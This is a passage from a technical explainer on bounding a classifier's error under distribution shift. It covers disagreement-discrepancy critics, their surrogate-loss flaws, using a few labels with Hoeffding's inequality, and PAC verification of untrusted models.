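The confidence threshold's estimate was too low 70% of the time, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time, so the method tends to be optimistic. The critic's bounds are much safer, partly because they are loose. Without the sampling term, the bound based on output scores failed in about a quarter of cases, even for networks trained without domain-adversarial training. Many of the cases also share datasets, so the 98.9% figure does not come from fully independent tests of the assumption.

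Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker results for domain-adversarial training. If a network's features don't distinguish new inputs from old ones, no simple critic that uses those features can behave very differently on the two. The discrepancy is then small whether or not the network is right on the new inputs.

The search can also miss the most harmful critic. Gradient methods cannot optimise a count of disagreements directly, so Rosenfeld and Garg replaced the count with a smooth function. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the critic that scores best on this function may not have the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. With their replacement function, the search found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, so many of the earlier bounds were lower than intended.

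Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, think the critic is often too pessimistic. Where old and new inputs overlap, the search rewards the critic both for agreeing with h and for disagreeing with it. They remove the reward for disagreeing there, assuming that h errs no more often on new inputs in the overlap than on old ones. This tightens the bounds, and they report that the bounds remain reliable, but the method then relies on another assumption that can be checked only with labels. They also show that the bound needs an extra λ if the correct labels themselves differ between the settings.

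### Using a few labels

A small number of labels from the new setting can replace these assumptions. The bound based on output scores was 15 points from the true error on average, with δ = 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 100 randomly chosen and correctly labelled new inputs give an upper limit on the error with a 15-point margin at the same confidence, whatever shift has occurred. The critic is therefore most useful when developers cannot get even 100 labels, or need a warning before the labels arrive.

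Labels can also help identify the kind of shift. In the example with one binary input, label shift implies that every new label is 1, while covariate shift implies that about 31% are 0. Under covariate shift, ten random labels would include at least one 0 about 98% of the time, and a single 0 rules out label shift. Ten 1s would be strong evidence against covariate shift but not proof of label shift, since the labels could have changed in some other way.

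An interactive proof may reduce the work of checking a model that someone else has trained. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised this idea in 2021 as PAC verification, because few people have the resources to repeat the data collection, labelling and computation behind a modern model. A verifier with limited resources questions a powerful, untrusted prover. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier that the model's error is close to the lowest in a given class, and a dishonest one should almost never succeed with a worse model. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) links this problem to testing whether functions in the class can distinguish a sample from a known distribution. Stavropoulos links the same testing problem to TDS learning. The guarantee applies to the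 distribution that the verifier's own examples come from, so a hospital would still need some labelled scans of its own.
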